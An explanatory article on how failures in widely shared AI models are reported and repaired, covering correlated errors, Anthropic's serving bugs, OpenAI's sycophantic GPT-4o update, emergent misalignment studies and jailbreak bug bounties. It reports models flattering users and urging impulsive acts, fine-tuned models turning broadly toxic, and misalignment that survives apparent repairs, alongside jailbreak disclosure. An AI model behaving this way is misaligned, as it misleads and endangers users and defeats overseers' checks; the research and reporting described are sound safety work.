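# Confidential reporting of AI failures that affect every user of a shared model

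## What is a failure in a shared AI model?

A shared AI model is one trained model that many products and people rely on at the same time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train large language models (programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece) and sell access to them. Thousands of other organisations build on these models. A bank might use one in its help desk while a software firm uses the same one in a code editor. A fault in the model can appear in all of these products, and a person who encounters it can't easily tell that others have too. Users, researchers, businesses and employees can bring these observations together by reporting them to the company behind the model or to a government body. They often report in confidence, because a report could reveal a method of attack or lead to the sender losing their job.

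### From the developer to the user

The developer is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. The deployer is the business or public body that builds the model into its own product. The deployer's software usually connects to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets it send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's reply.

A pharmacy chain might have a chat assistant on its website. When a customer types a question, the pharmacy's software adds its own instructions, such as to discuss only medicines, and sends the whole text to the model through an API. The software may filter the reply before the customer reads it. The website may not show which model wrote the reply.

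The customer sees that one reply. The pharmacy can look through its own logs, if it keeps them, but not those of a rival chain that uses the same model. The developer has by far the widest view, because its servers handle the requests of both chains and of most other deployers. That view is still incomplete, because some deployers reach the model through a cloud company, or under contracts that stop the developer from storing what they send. Other developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gave Meta as an example of a company that published weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that sold access only through an API. It also described an information deficit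 between industry and government, and noted that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not deal with this kind of model at all.

A fault in a shared model can be easier to recognize across many sites than at one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 20,000 questions about drug doses. A pharmacy whose customers ask 200 such questions a day will encounter the fault about once every 100 days, and will probably put it down to chance if it notices at all. A thousand such pharmacies using the same model will together give out about ten dangerous answers a day.

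The layers between model and user also make a fault hard to describe. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI faults and designed a common form for sending reports to them. Developers told the team that "Claude", the name of Anthropic's model, covers several model families, versions and modes, and that people use it through a website, an API or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a fault, the developer needs to know which of these the reporter was using and where in the world they were. Most of the channels' forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

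### How one fault reaches many products

In the simplest case, every product calls the same model. Researchers worried about this before chatbots were common, mostly in connection with hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that sharing an algorithm can leave competing firms worse off even in normal times, whereas the usual fear was that it would do badly after a shock. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the example of the vendor HireVue, which by its own count had 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. They also pointed out that a vendor can customise its system for each client. Deployers can also customise language models, and their instructions and filters may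 hide a fault in one product and bring it out in another.

Products can also run on fine-tuned copies of a model, which a deployer or its supplier has trained further on its own examples. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether the original's faults survive this. They measured the ratio of how often several systems all fail the same person to how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. If three systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants independently, all three will reject one applicant in a thousand. If all three reject ten in a thousand, the ratio is 10, and the systems are failing the same people. The ratio was reliably higher for systems that shared training data but, to the researchers' surprise, not always for systems that shared an underlying model. Systems failed on the same cases much more when the researchers trained only a small final layer on top of the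 unchanged model than when they adjusted the whole model. They worked with CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's, so the result may not carry over in detail. It does suggest that a product keeps more of the original's faults when the adaptation is lighter.

Finally, models from different developers may have the same weakness even though nobody copied anything. Some overlap would not be surprising, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Longpre and colleagues cite direct evidence of shared security weaknesses, from work on "universal" flaws that affect many companies' systems at once. Researchers have also tried to measure the overlap in ordinary mistakes, but they disagree about what the measurements mean.

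### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

The largest measurement comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford evaluation. For each pair of models, it counts how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. On the Hugging Face set, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

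Pairs of models from the same company matched more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when company and design differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with accuracy using a different measure. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the test questions. On those questions, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. A deployer who switched from one to the other to escape a fault would very likely have encountered the same fault again.

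Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer instead ranked applicants with a language model drawn at random from the set, around 20% got none.

Part of this overlap may arise because some questions are hard enough that even unrelated models fail on them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-analysed the same two leaderboards with a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the Kim study.

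They did not conclude that the overlap is an illusion, because the correction can hide real overlap. It estimates how hard each question is from the models' failures, so if all the models in the pool share a blind spot, the method treats it as difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed this by running the method on OpenAI's models alone, which surely have much in common. The excess agreement came out as noise, and it grew as they added other companies' models to the pool. They say they cannot tell which of the two explanations is right for Helm.

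A study of newer models has not settled the question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions, using a scale where 0 means no more shared wrong answers than chance would give and 1 is the maximum. It also estimated how similar the models' ordinary writing was by measuring how much space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' texts together. Pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 and pairs with the least similar averaged 0.086, so even the least similar pairs were above chance on average. But the chance baseline accounts for how tempting each wrong answer is and uses each model's overall error rate. It does not seem to remove the effect of hard questions, so Jo and colleagues' objection would still apply.

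The cause of the overlap hardly matters to a business that keeps a second company's model as a backup, since both models fail on the same question either way. It matters more to someone filing a report. If the overlap comes from shared training material, a fault in one model is a good reason to warn the other developers. If it comes from hard questions, those developers would learn little from the warning that they could not have guessed. These studies all score answers to test questions or ratings of CVs, and none measures how often harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a user to self-harm, recurs across different companies' models.

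### Flaw, hazard, near miss and incident

People who report AI failures use four words that are easily confused but have different meanings. The definitions below come from Longpre and colleagues and from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, the standard text, which Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries. The example is a model that gives the adult dose of a painkiller when asked about a small child.

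| Term | Published meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or unstated policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects (Longpre and colleagues) | The model tends to give the adult dose when the question leaves out the child's weight |
| Hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident (Perset and Aranda) | A pharmacy puts the model into its chat assistant and has nobody check the doses |
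| Near miss | An event that could have led to an incident; a kind of hazard (Perset and Aranda) | A father gets the wrong dose from the assistant, reads the packet and does not give it |
| Incident | An event that directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, to a breach of rights, or to disruption of critical infrastructure (Perset and Aranda) | Another father gives the dose and the child falls ill |

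Sources define an incident differently. Longpre and colleagues count a policy violation as an incident, so the wrong reply could be one even if nobody acted on it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes events that could have caused harm, so the first father's near miss is also an incident under its definition. Totals from two databases are therefore comparable only if both used the same definition. The laws that require developers to report use narrower definitions.

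The distinction between a flaw and an incident matters most for a shared model. Unlike a flaw, an incident has a date, a place and usually a victim. One flaw can produce hundreds of small incidents in different products and countries, each too minor for anyone to pursue. Perset and Aranda's definition allows for these cases by including a "series of events", and they explain that minor incidents may add up to a serious one. Some flaws are also hard to remove because they are tendencies with no single location in the model.

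Someone has to connect separate reports of the same failure, and the OECD's template for incident reports does not make this easy. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the template, in which seven of the 29 fields are compulsory, including the title, the severity and the type of harm. The optional fields include the AI system's name and version, whether the incident involved the underlying model, and how widely the system is used. Two pharmacies on different continents could therefore each file a complete report about the same flaw without mentioning the model they share.

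### Who receives a report, and what the recipient knows

A report can go to the developer, which is usually the only party able to change the model. It can also go to a public database such as the AI Incident Database, which cannot fix the model but can group similar cases. Industry and technical bodies take reports too. For example, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University coordinates between companies affected by the same software weakness, and has begun to handle AI cases. Finally, a report can go to a government, through a cybersecurity agency or whichever office the law names.

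These recipients do not automatically pass reports on to one another. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same weakness. Kolt and colleagues had earlier proposed a sharing scheme in which developers would give commercially sensitive details of how they build their models only to governments. They would share information about harms and near misses with governments, independent experts, and other developers that also contribute reports.

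Reports can also be confidential or anonymous, two words that people tend to use loosely. The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but may not reveal the name, or may not publish the contents. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it. An engineer who reports confidentially has to trust the recipient to protect her name, but she can answer follow-up questions. This helps a great deal when a fault appears once in 20,000 replies and the developer cannot reproduce it. If she reports anonymously, she doesn't have to trust anyone with her name, but the developer may be unable to ask which version she was using. Only three of the 12 channels in Longpre and colleagues' survey accepted anonymous reports. The OECD's form requires information about the submitter, so a report made on it can be confidential but not anonymous.

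Leaving out the reporter's name may not keep a report about a shared model confidential. A convincing report usually quotes the faulty reply and gives the time it appeared, and a developer that keeps its traffic logs could use both to find the account that received the reply.

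## Which model failures can be patched, and which cannot?

When a developer receives a report of a bad reply, its engineers have to find out what kind of fault caused it. Some faults are patchable defects, whose cause engineers can find, correct and show to be gone without retraining the model. Others are diffuse behaviours, which are tendencies of the whole model that appear at some rate across many uses and can't be corrected in any single place. The pharmacy's chat assistant could give a customer the same wrong dose for either reason.

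Engineers can sort most cases by asking four questions:

1. Can they make the failure happen again?
2. Can they locate its cause?
3. Can they verify that a fix worked?
4. Does the fix leave the model's other behaviour as it was?

An ordinary software bug usually passes all four tests. If a pharmacy's website crashes whenever a customer enters a birth year before 1930, an engineer can enter 1929, find the faulty line of code, change it and enter 1929 again. She can then run the site's other checks to see whether anything else broke.

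Language models make even the first step harder because they usually pick each next piece of text at random from a list of likely candidates, so the same question can get different replies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this variation in replies among the barriers to monitoring AI products. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that this variability can make an incident difficult to reproduce.

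A rare failure takes many attempts to reproduce. Suppose again that a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 20,000 questions about drug doses. An engineer who asks it 20,000 such questions still has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, and she needs to ask about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Checking the repair takes about as many questions. If the repaired model gives 60,000 safe answers in a row, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is now below one in 20,000.

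### Three bugs in the systems that run Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers than before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs that overlapped in time. The bugs were in the serving infrastructure, the software and chips that run a model and carry requests to it, and not in the trained models.

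The earliest was a routing error. On August 5, Anthropic's systems began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected far more than others.

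On August 25, a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's servers began to corrupt the models' output. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and programmers saw obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

These two bugs pass the four tests fairly easily. Engineers could count the misrouted requests, correct the routing rule and count again. They removed the corrupted text by undoing the change that caused it, and added a check for unexpected characters to their release process. Neither repair changed the models' weights, so neither should have affected the models' other behavior.

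The remaining bug was much harder to pin down. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word, sets aside the very unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. To do this quickly on Google's TPU chips, Anthropic's software used a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Under some conditions the shortcut returned wrong results and dropped the most probable word. The fault depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

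Anthropic confirmed this bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user complaints that fitted the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which slightly changed which of the less likely words a model could choose, and Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to adjust their settings. Engineers could patch the bug without reproducing it on every model because its cause was in code they could replace.

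Anthropic took about a month to get from the first bug to the first fix, for several reasons. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones not sent in as feedback, so they lacked the examples they needed. The complaints also contradicted one another. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own service in its worst hour, so two deployers of the same model could have honestly reported opposite results.

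Anthropic gave a similar explanation for a later series of problems with Claude Code. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said the problems had "specific technical causes" and that it had shipped the fixes.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode.

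OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to sample questions, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. One signal might score correctness and another safety, and OpenAI decides how much weight each gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of a user, and included fresher training data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

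In OpenAI's tests before launch, results on the standard question sets looked fine, and the small share of real users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were not looking for flattery in particular, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

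OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The flattery was easy to reproduce because it was noticeable in everyday conversations, but it was hard to patch. OpenAI could point to a combination of training changes that caused it, but not to a part of the model that it could remove. It also had no measure of sycophancy to verify a repair, and began adding one to its release process only after the rollback. Going back to the old version also meant losing whatever the update had improved.

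The rollback worked because OpenAI still had a version that behaved better, though that version may also have been sycophantic. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, and the company described the restored version only as having "more balanced responses".

### A habit that survived its own repair

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed history of a diffuse behaviour that was odd but mostly harmless. It explains why the company's models had begun to fill their answers with goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked the team investigating the complaints to count how often the word appeared. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since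 the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in its other responses. The team then compared training replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality had given higher scores to the replies that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

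OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that the reward made the habit more common, some of the model's replies went into later training data, and training on those replies strengthened the habit further. A search of the data used to train GPT-5.5 found many examples, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

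In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction telling the model not to mention the creatures.

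The goblins came closer to passing the tests than the flattery did, because OpenAI found a cause in training and had an easy way to measure progress. But getting from the first count to the cause took several months and two generations of models, and the proper repair could only help models that OpenAI had yet to train. The goblins were also about as easy a case as a diffuse behaviour can be. Anyone can search for the word "goblin", but there is no equivalent word to search for when a model too readily agrees with a frightened user's delusions.

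### Why training spreads a behaviour through the model

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, including answering questions about poetry and about painkillers. Training adjusts those weights without storing each lesson separately. Training a habit into one kind of reply can therefore change other kinds, as it did with the goblins.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes, then asked the models about unrelated subjects. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in two controls, one using secure code and the other using insecure code presented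 as teaching material. The apparent purpose of the examples therefore seems to have made the difference, rather than narrow training in general or insecure code in itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also found the effect after reinforcement learning (training by reward, as in the GPT-4o update), after fine-tuning on various artificial datasets, and in models that had never had safety training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, and found several that corresponded to "misaligned personas". One of these, a toxic persona, controlled the behaviour more strongly than any other.

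Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single patterns in well-behaved models made up to 62% of their replies misaligned, and adjusting the patterns in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents from an open training collection for the source of these patterns, they kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

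Engineers may be able to find the pattern behind a diffuse behaviour inside the model and turn it down, which could one day make some of these failures patchable. But the pattern isn't a mistake in the way that Anthropic's routing rule was. The model picked it up from stories scattered across its training text, and fine-tuning only made it stronger. The model probably draws on the same material when a novelist asks for a convincing villain, so turning the pattern down everywhere might fail the fourth test.

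Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity tended to increase with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. Twelve models is a small sample, and Betley's team had seen the effect in a model with 32 billion parameters, so there may be no sharp cut-off. If the link with size holds, though, the effect is most likely in the large models that many businesses share. The models in the study usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Customers who cannot inspect a closed model during fine-tuning could instead train in smaller steps, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

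### Can more training remove it?

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested repair more systematically, pairing 12 ways of causing misalignment with 12 ways of repairing it in each of three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most repairs left a low rate of misaligned replies, whether or not the repair was related to the original cause.

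Two other results give reason for caution here. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. They reproduced the original effect, but most of the quick recovery disappeared when the good and bad examples had replies of similar length. Some of the apparent repair may therefore have come from a superficial difference in reply length.

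*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a more serious problem for anyone who has to certify a fix. The paper studied three common remedies. One mixes harmless examples into the bad training data. Another adds further training on examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not carry it over to ordinary requests. All three seemed to succeed when the researchers asked general questions. But when a question resembled the original unsafe training material, the model was as broadly misaligned as an untreated one.

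This also casts some doubt on the 12-by-12 experiment, because it scored every repair on one broad set of questions, which might never have triggered a fault of this kind. A developer who tests a repaired model the same way could announce a fix in good faith while the fault persisted in one deployer's product. The deployer whose customers ask questions that trigger the fault might be the only one able to notice it.

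All of these experiments use models that researchers misaligned on purpose. They show that a narrow cause can have a broad effect and that a repair can hide that effect, but not how often either happens in commercial models. The flattery and goblin cases are better evidence about commercial models.

### What each repair leaves behind

A developer facing a diffuse behaviour has four main repairs to choose from, and often uses more than one.

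| Repair | What the developer does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Checks text on its way to or from the model and blocks some of it | The tendency itself, plus any wording that the filter misses |
| System instruction | Tells the model, with every conversation, to avoid the behaviour | The tendency itself, wherever a product lacks the instruction |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into service | The earlier version's own faults |
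| Retraining | Changes the examples or rewards and trains the model further | Possibly a hidden remnant, and possibly damage to other abilities |

A filter suits failures with a recognisable form, such as a Thai word in an English answer, though it would also need to let through answers to users who are learning Thai. OpenAI had a similar problem when it searched its training data for creature words, because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. Flattery would be even harder to filter, since the same praise can be deserved in one conversation and harmful in another.

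System instructions are quick to add, and OpenAI used one within days of the GPT-4o release. They can also be clumsy. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reported that the Codex instruction appeared twice and forbade mentioning a list of creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction only suppresses the model's habit of mentioning these creatures, and OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the habit back. Deployers who use the same model through the API with their own instructions get the habit too, unless they forbid it.

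Rollback is the cleanest repair when a recent update introduced the fault. To remove the goblin metaphors this way, OpenAI would have had to return to a model from before GPT-5.1 and give up several generations of improvement.

Retraining is the only one of the four that tries to change the tendency itself, and it can do harm. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) misaligned two open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with several fine-tuning methods and then tried to realign them. LoRA, a common method, cut Llama's average usefulness score from 77.52 to 55.78 because it weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. Another method, IA3, hardly affected usefulness. Gemma's usefulness stayed roughly stable. Most of the methods did little to make the misaligned models safer. The outcome depends so much on the model and the method that a developer has to test each repair separately.

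### How many reports does it take to see a change?

All of this assumes somebody has noticed the behaviour. A rare fault, or a change in its rate, is easier to see across many pharmacies than at one.

Suppose 200 deployers use the same model and each handles 20,000 conversations a month, or 4 million in total. After an update, the rate of a harmful reply rises from one in 200,000 conversations to one in 100,000.

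If the cases are rare and independent, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the expected count. With 20 cases expected, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so a month with 40 cases is about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected count.

| Who is counting | Expected cases before | Expected cases after | Increase in standard deviations | Chance of two or more cases after the update |
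|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8% |
| All 200 deployers together | 20 | 40 | 4.5 | Almost certain |
| All 200, if 1 case in 50 reaches a report | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 19% |

A single deployer will most likely see no cases after the update, just as it saw none before. It has less than a 2% chance of seeing two cases in a month, and even two would look like bad luck. Anyone with the pooled count would have no doubt that the rate had changed, because at the old rate a month with 40 or more cases would occur by chance only about once in 19,000 months.

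That advantage disappears if the pool contains only what people choose to report. If people report one case in 50, there is a 45% chance that no report arrives in the month after the update. The chance of two or more is 19%, but it was already 6% before the update, so two reports are very weak evidence of a change. At this reporting rate, it would take 50 months to gather as much evidence as the full count gives in one.

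The calculation depends on several assumptions, some of which will fail in real cases. The assumption that cases are independent is easily broken, because cases arrive in clusters when one upset user repeats a question, or when a screenshot spreads and others copy the request. If each underlying event produced five cases, the standard deviation would rise from 4.5 to 10, and the jump from 20 to 40 would be only two standard deviations.

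It also assumes a known baseline of 20 cases, but often nobody knows the baseline. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST review by Rao and colleagues asked whether anyone had established baselines, and called for agreed thresholds that would trigger a response. If the only guide is a single earlier month with 20 cases, that count also varies by chance, which reduces the evidence from 4.5 to about 2.6 standard deviations.

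The share of cases that people report also has to stay the same. If a newspaper article prompts twice as many people to complain, the number of reports doubles even though the model hasn't changed.

Finally, the pooled row assumes that someone can recognise every harmful reply. A developer would need software to search 4 million conversations. If that software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would raise about 400 false alarms a month, and people would have to read the flagged conversations to find the 20 extra cases. This is one reason why a developer that can see nearly all its traffic can still need reports, since a person who reports a case has already read the conversation.

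### What a report needs to contain

A report on a patchable defect should help an engineer reproduce one failure. It needs the exact model version, the platform the reporter used (such as the developer's own API or a cloud company's), the time, and the full request and reply. The platform and time matter because, with the Anthropic bugs, the same request could fail on one platform and work on another, or fail one day and work the next. The report should also include any change the reporter has found that stops the failure, such as switching to another version, since that narrows down the cause. After fixing the defect, the developer can tell everyone concerned which versions had it and which release contains the fix.

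For a diffuse behaviour, one failed conversation is an example and doesn't establish much more. The developer needs four other things:

- The rate, given as two numbers: how many conversations the reporter checked and how many went wrong. It also helps to say how the reporter chose them and who judged them.
- The conditions under which the behaviour appears, including the subject, the kind of user, the product's own instructions and filters, and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model. Without the "Nerdy" label on its traffic, OpenAI would have had a much harder search.
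- Sample conversations, including some from the same conditions in which the model behaved well. Engineers can turn these into a test for judging a repair, which is what OpenAI lacked for flattery. They should come from the actual product, because a general question may not trigger what is left after a repair.
- The versions of the model that the reporter compared, and the rate in each. An increase after an update suggests that a rollback might help. If earlier versions behave the same way, it probably won't.

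For the pharmacy, such a report might explain that staff had read 9,000 conversations about children's medicines from after the June update and found three that gave an adult dose, each in reply to a question that left out the child's weight. They had found none in 9,000 similar conversations from before the update. The pharmacy might reasonably hesitate to report such weak evidence, but the report is worth sending because the developer can add both totals of 9,000 to the totals from other pharmacies, which it can't do with a screenshot.

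## How can users and researchers report a flaw?

Suppose a university researcher who studies children's medicines sends a widely used model 60,000 dosing questions through its API. Three of the replies give the adult dose for a small child. She tries a second company's model and finds the same mistake. She works for neither company, so she can't rely on the laws that protect AI company employees who report flaws.

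Users and researchers can write to the developers, apply to a bug bounty program, contact a body that coordinates between companies, or submit the case to a public database. California also accepts reports from the public through Cal OES, its emergency services office, but only about a narrow class of serious events.

### The developer's own inbox

Researchers often don't know which channel to use, or that one exists. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Many researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels or weren't sure which flaws to report there.

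OpenAI's form for reporting content that breaks its policies is probably the closest fit for a wrong dose. Google lets users give a reply a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", or file a legal complaint. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tried both options. The thumbs-down brought no acknowledgement and no way to track the report, and the legal form carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither had room to describe a method of attack rather than a particular reply. The dosing researcher would have a similar problem, because she could flag three bad replies, but Google would also need to know that they came from 60,000 questions.

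Barton-Cooper and Gleave study jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. They want better terms for researchers like themselves, but they also have first-hand experience of the reporting channels. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asks people to report model problems by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a jailbreak with screenshots of dangerous output and got only an automated reply. One unanswered email doesn't show how often the company ignores reports. Gleave's experience is more informative because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. Even with his personal contacts, he finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is and don't promise to act on it.

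The two authors suggest that some of the silence comes from fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Legal scholars have raised the same concern since 2024. The evidence that this fear affects how companies treat reports is indirect.

### What bug bounties leave out

A bug bounty is a payment offered to outsiders who find and report faults. AI developers took the idea from software security, and many of their programmes still focus on security problems such as stolen data or access to other people's accounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks and problems with a model's content from their vulnerability reporting programmes.

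OpenAI widened its scope in March 2026 with a Safety Bug Bounty, which takes reports through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The programme lists the kinds of abuse it covers. For other flaws, OpenAI considers a reward case by case if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An answer that gives the wrong dose for a child clearly meets the first condition but probably fails the second, because the behaviour is diffuse and the researcher can't name a step that would remove it. OpenAI has an obvious reason to pay for faults it can fix, but under this rule many diffuse behaviours go back to the ordinary inbox.

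Google has defended its own exclusion on similar grounds, saying that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions can be correct, since a filter works better against a jailbreak with a recognisable form than against a wrong dose.

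The larger rewards are in private programmes. OpenAI's programme on biological risks raised its payment for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, from $25,000 to $50,000. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement covering everything they type, receive and find. Anthropic has a similar programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants need its consent to disclose even resolved faults. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

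Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 has much more open terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also report the finding to other affected developers, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Anthropic opened this programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic understood that someone had shared a potential jailbreak with the government, and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. A report can therefore reach an authority that can withdraw a model, while the model's engineers receive nothing they can test.

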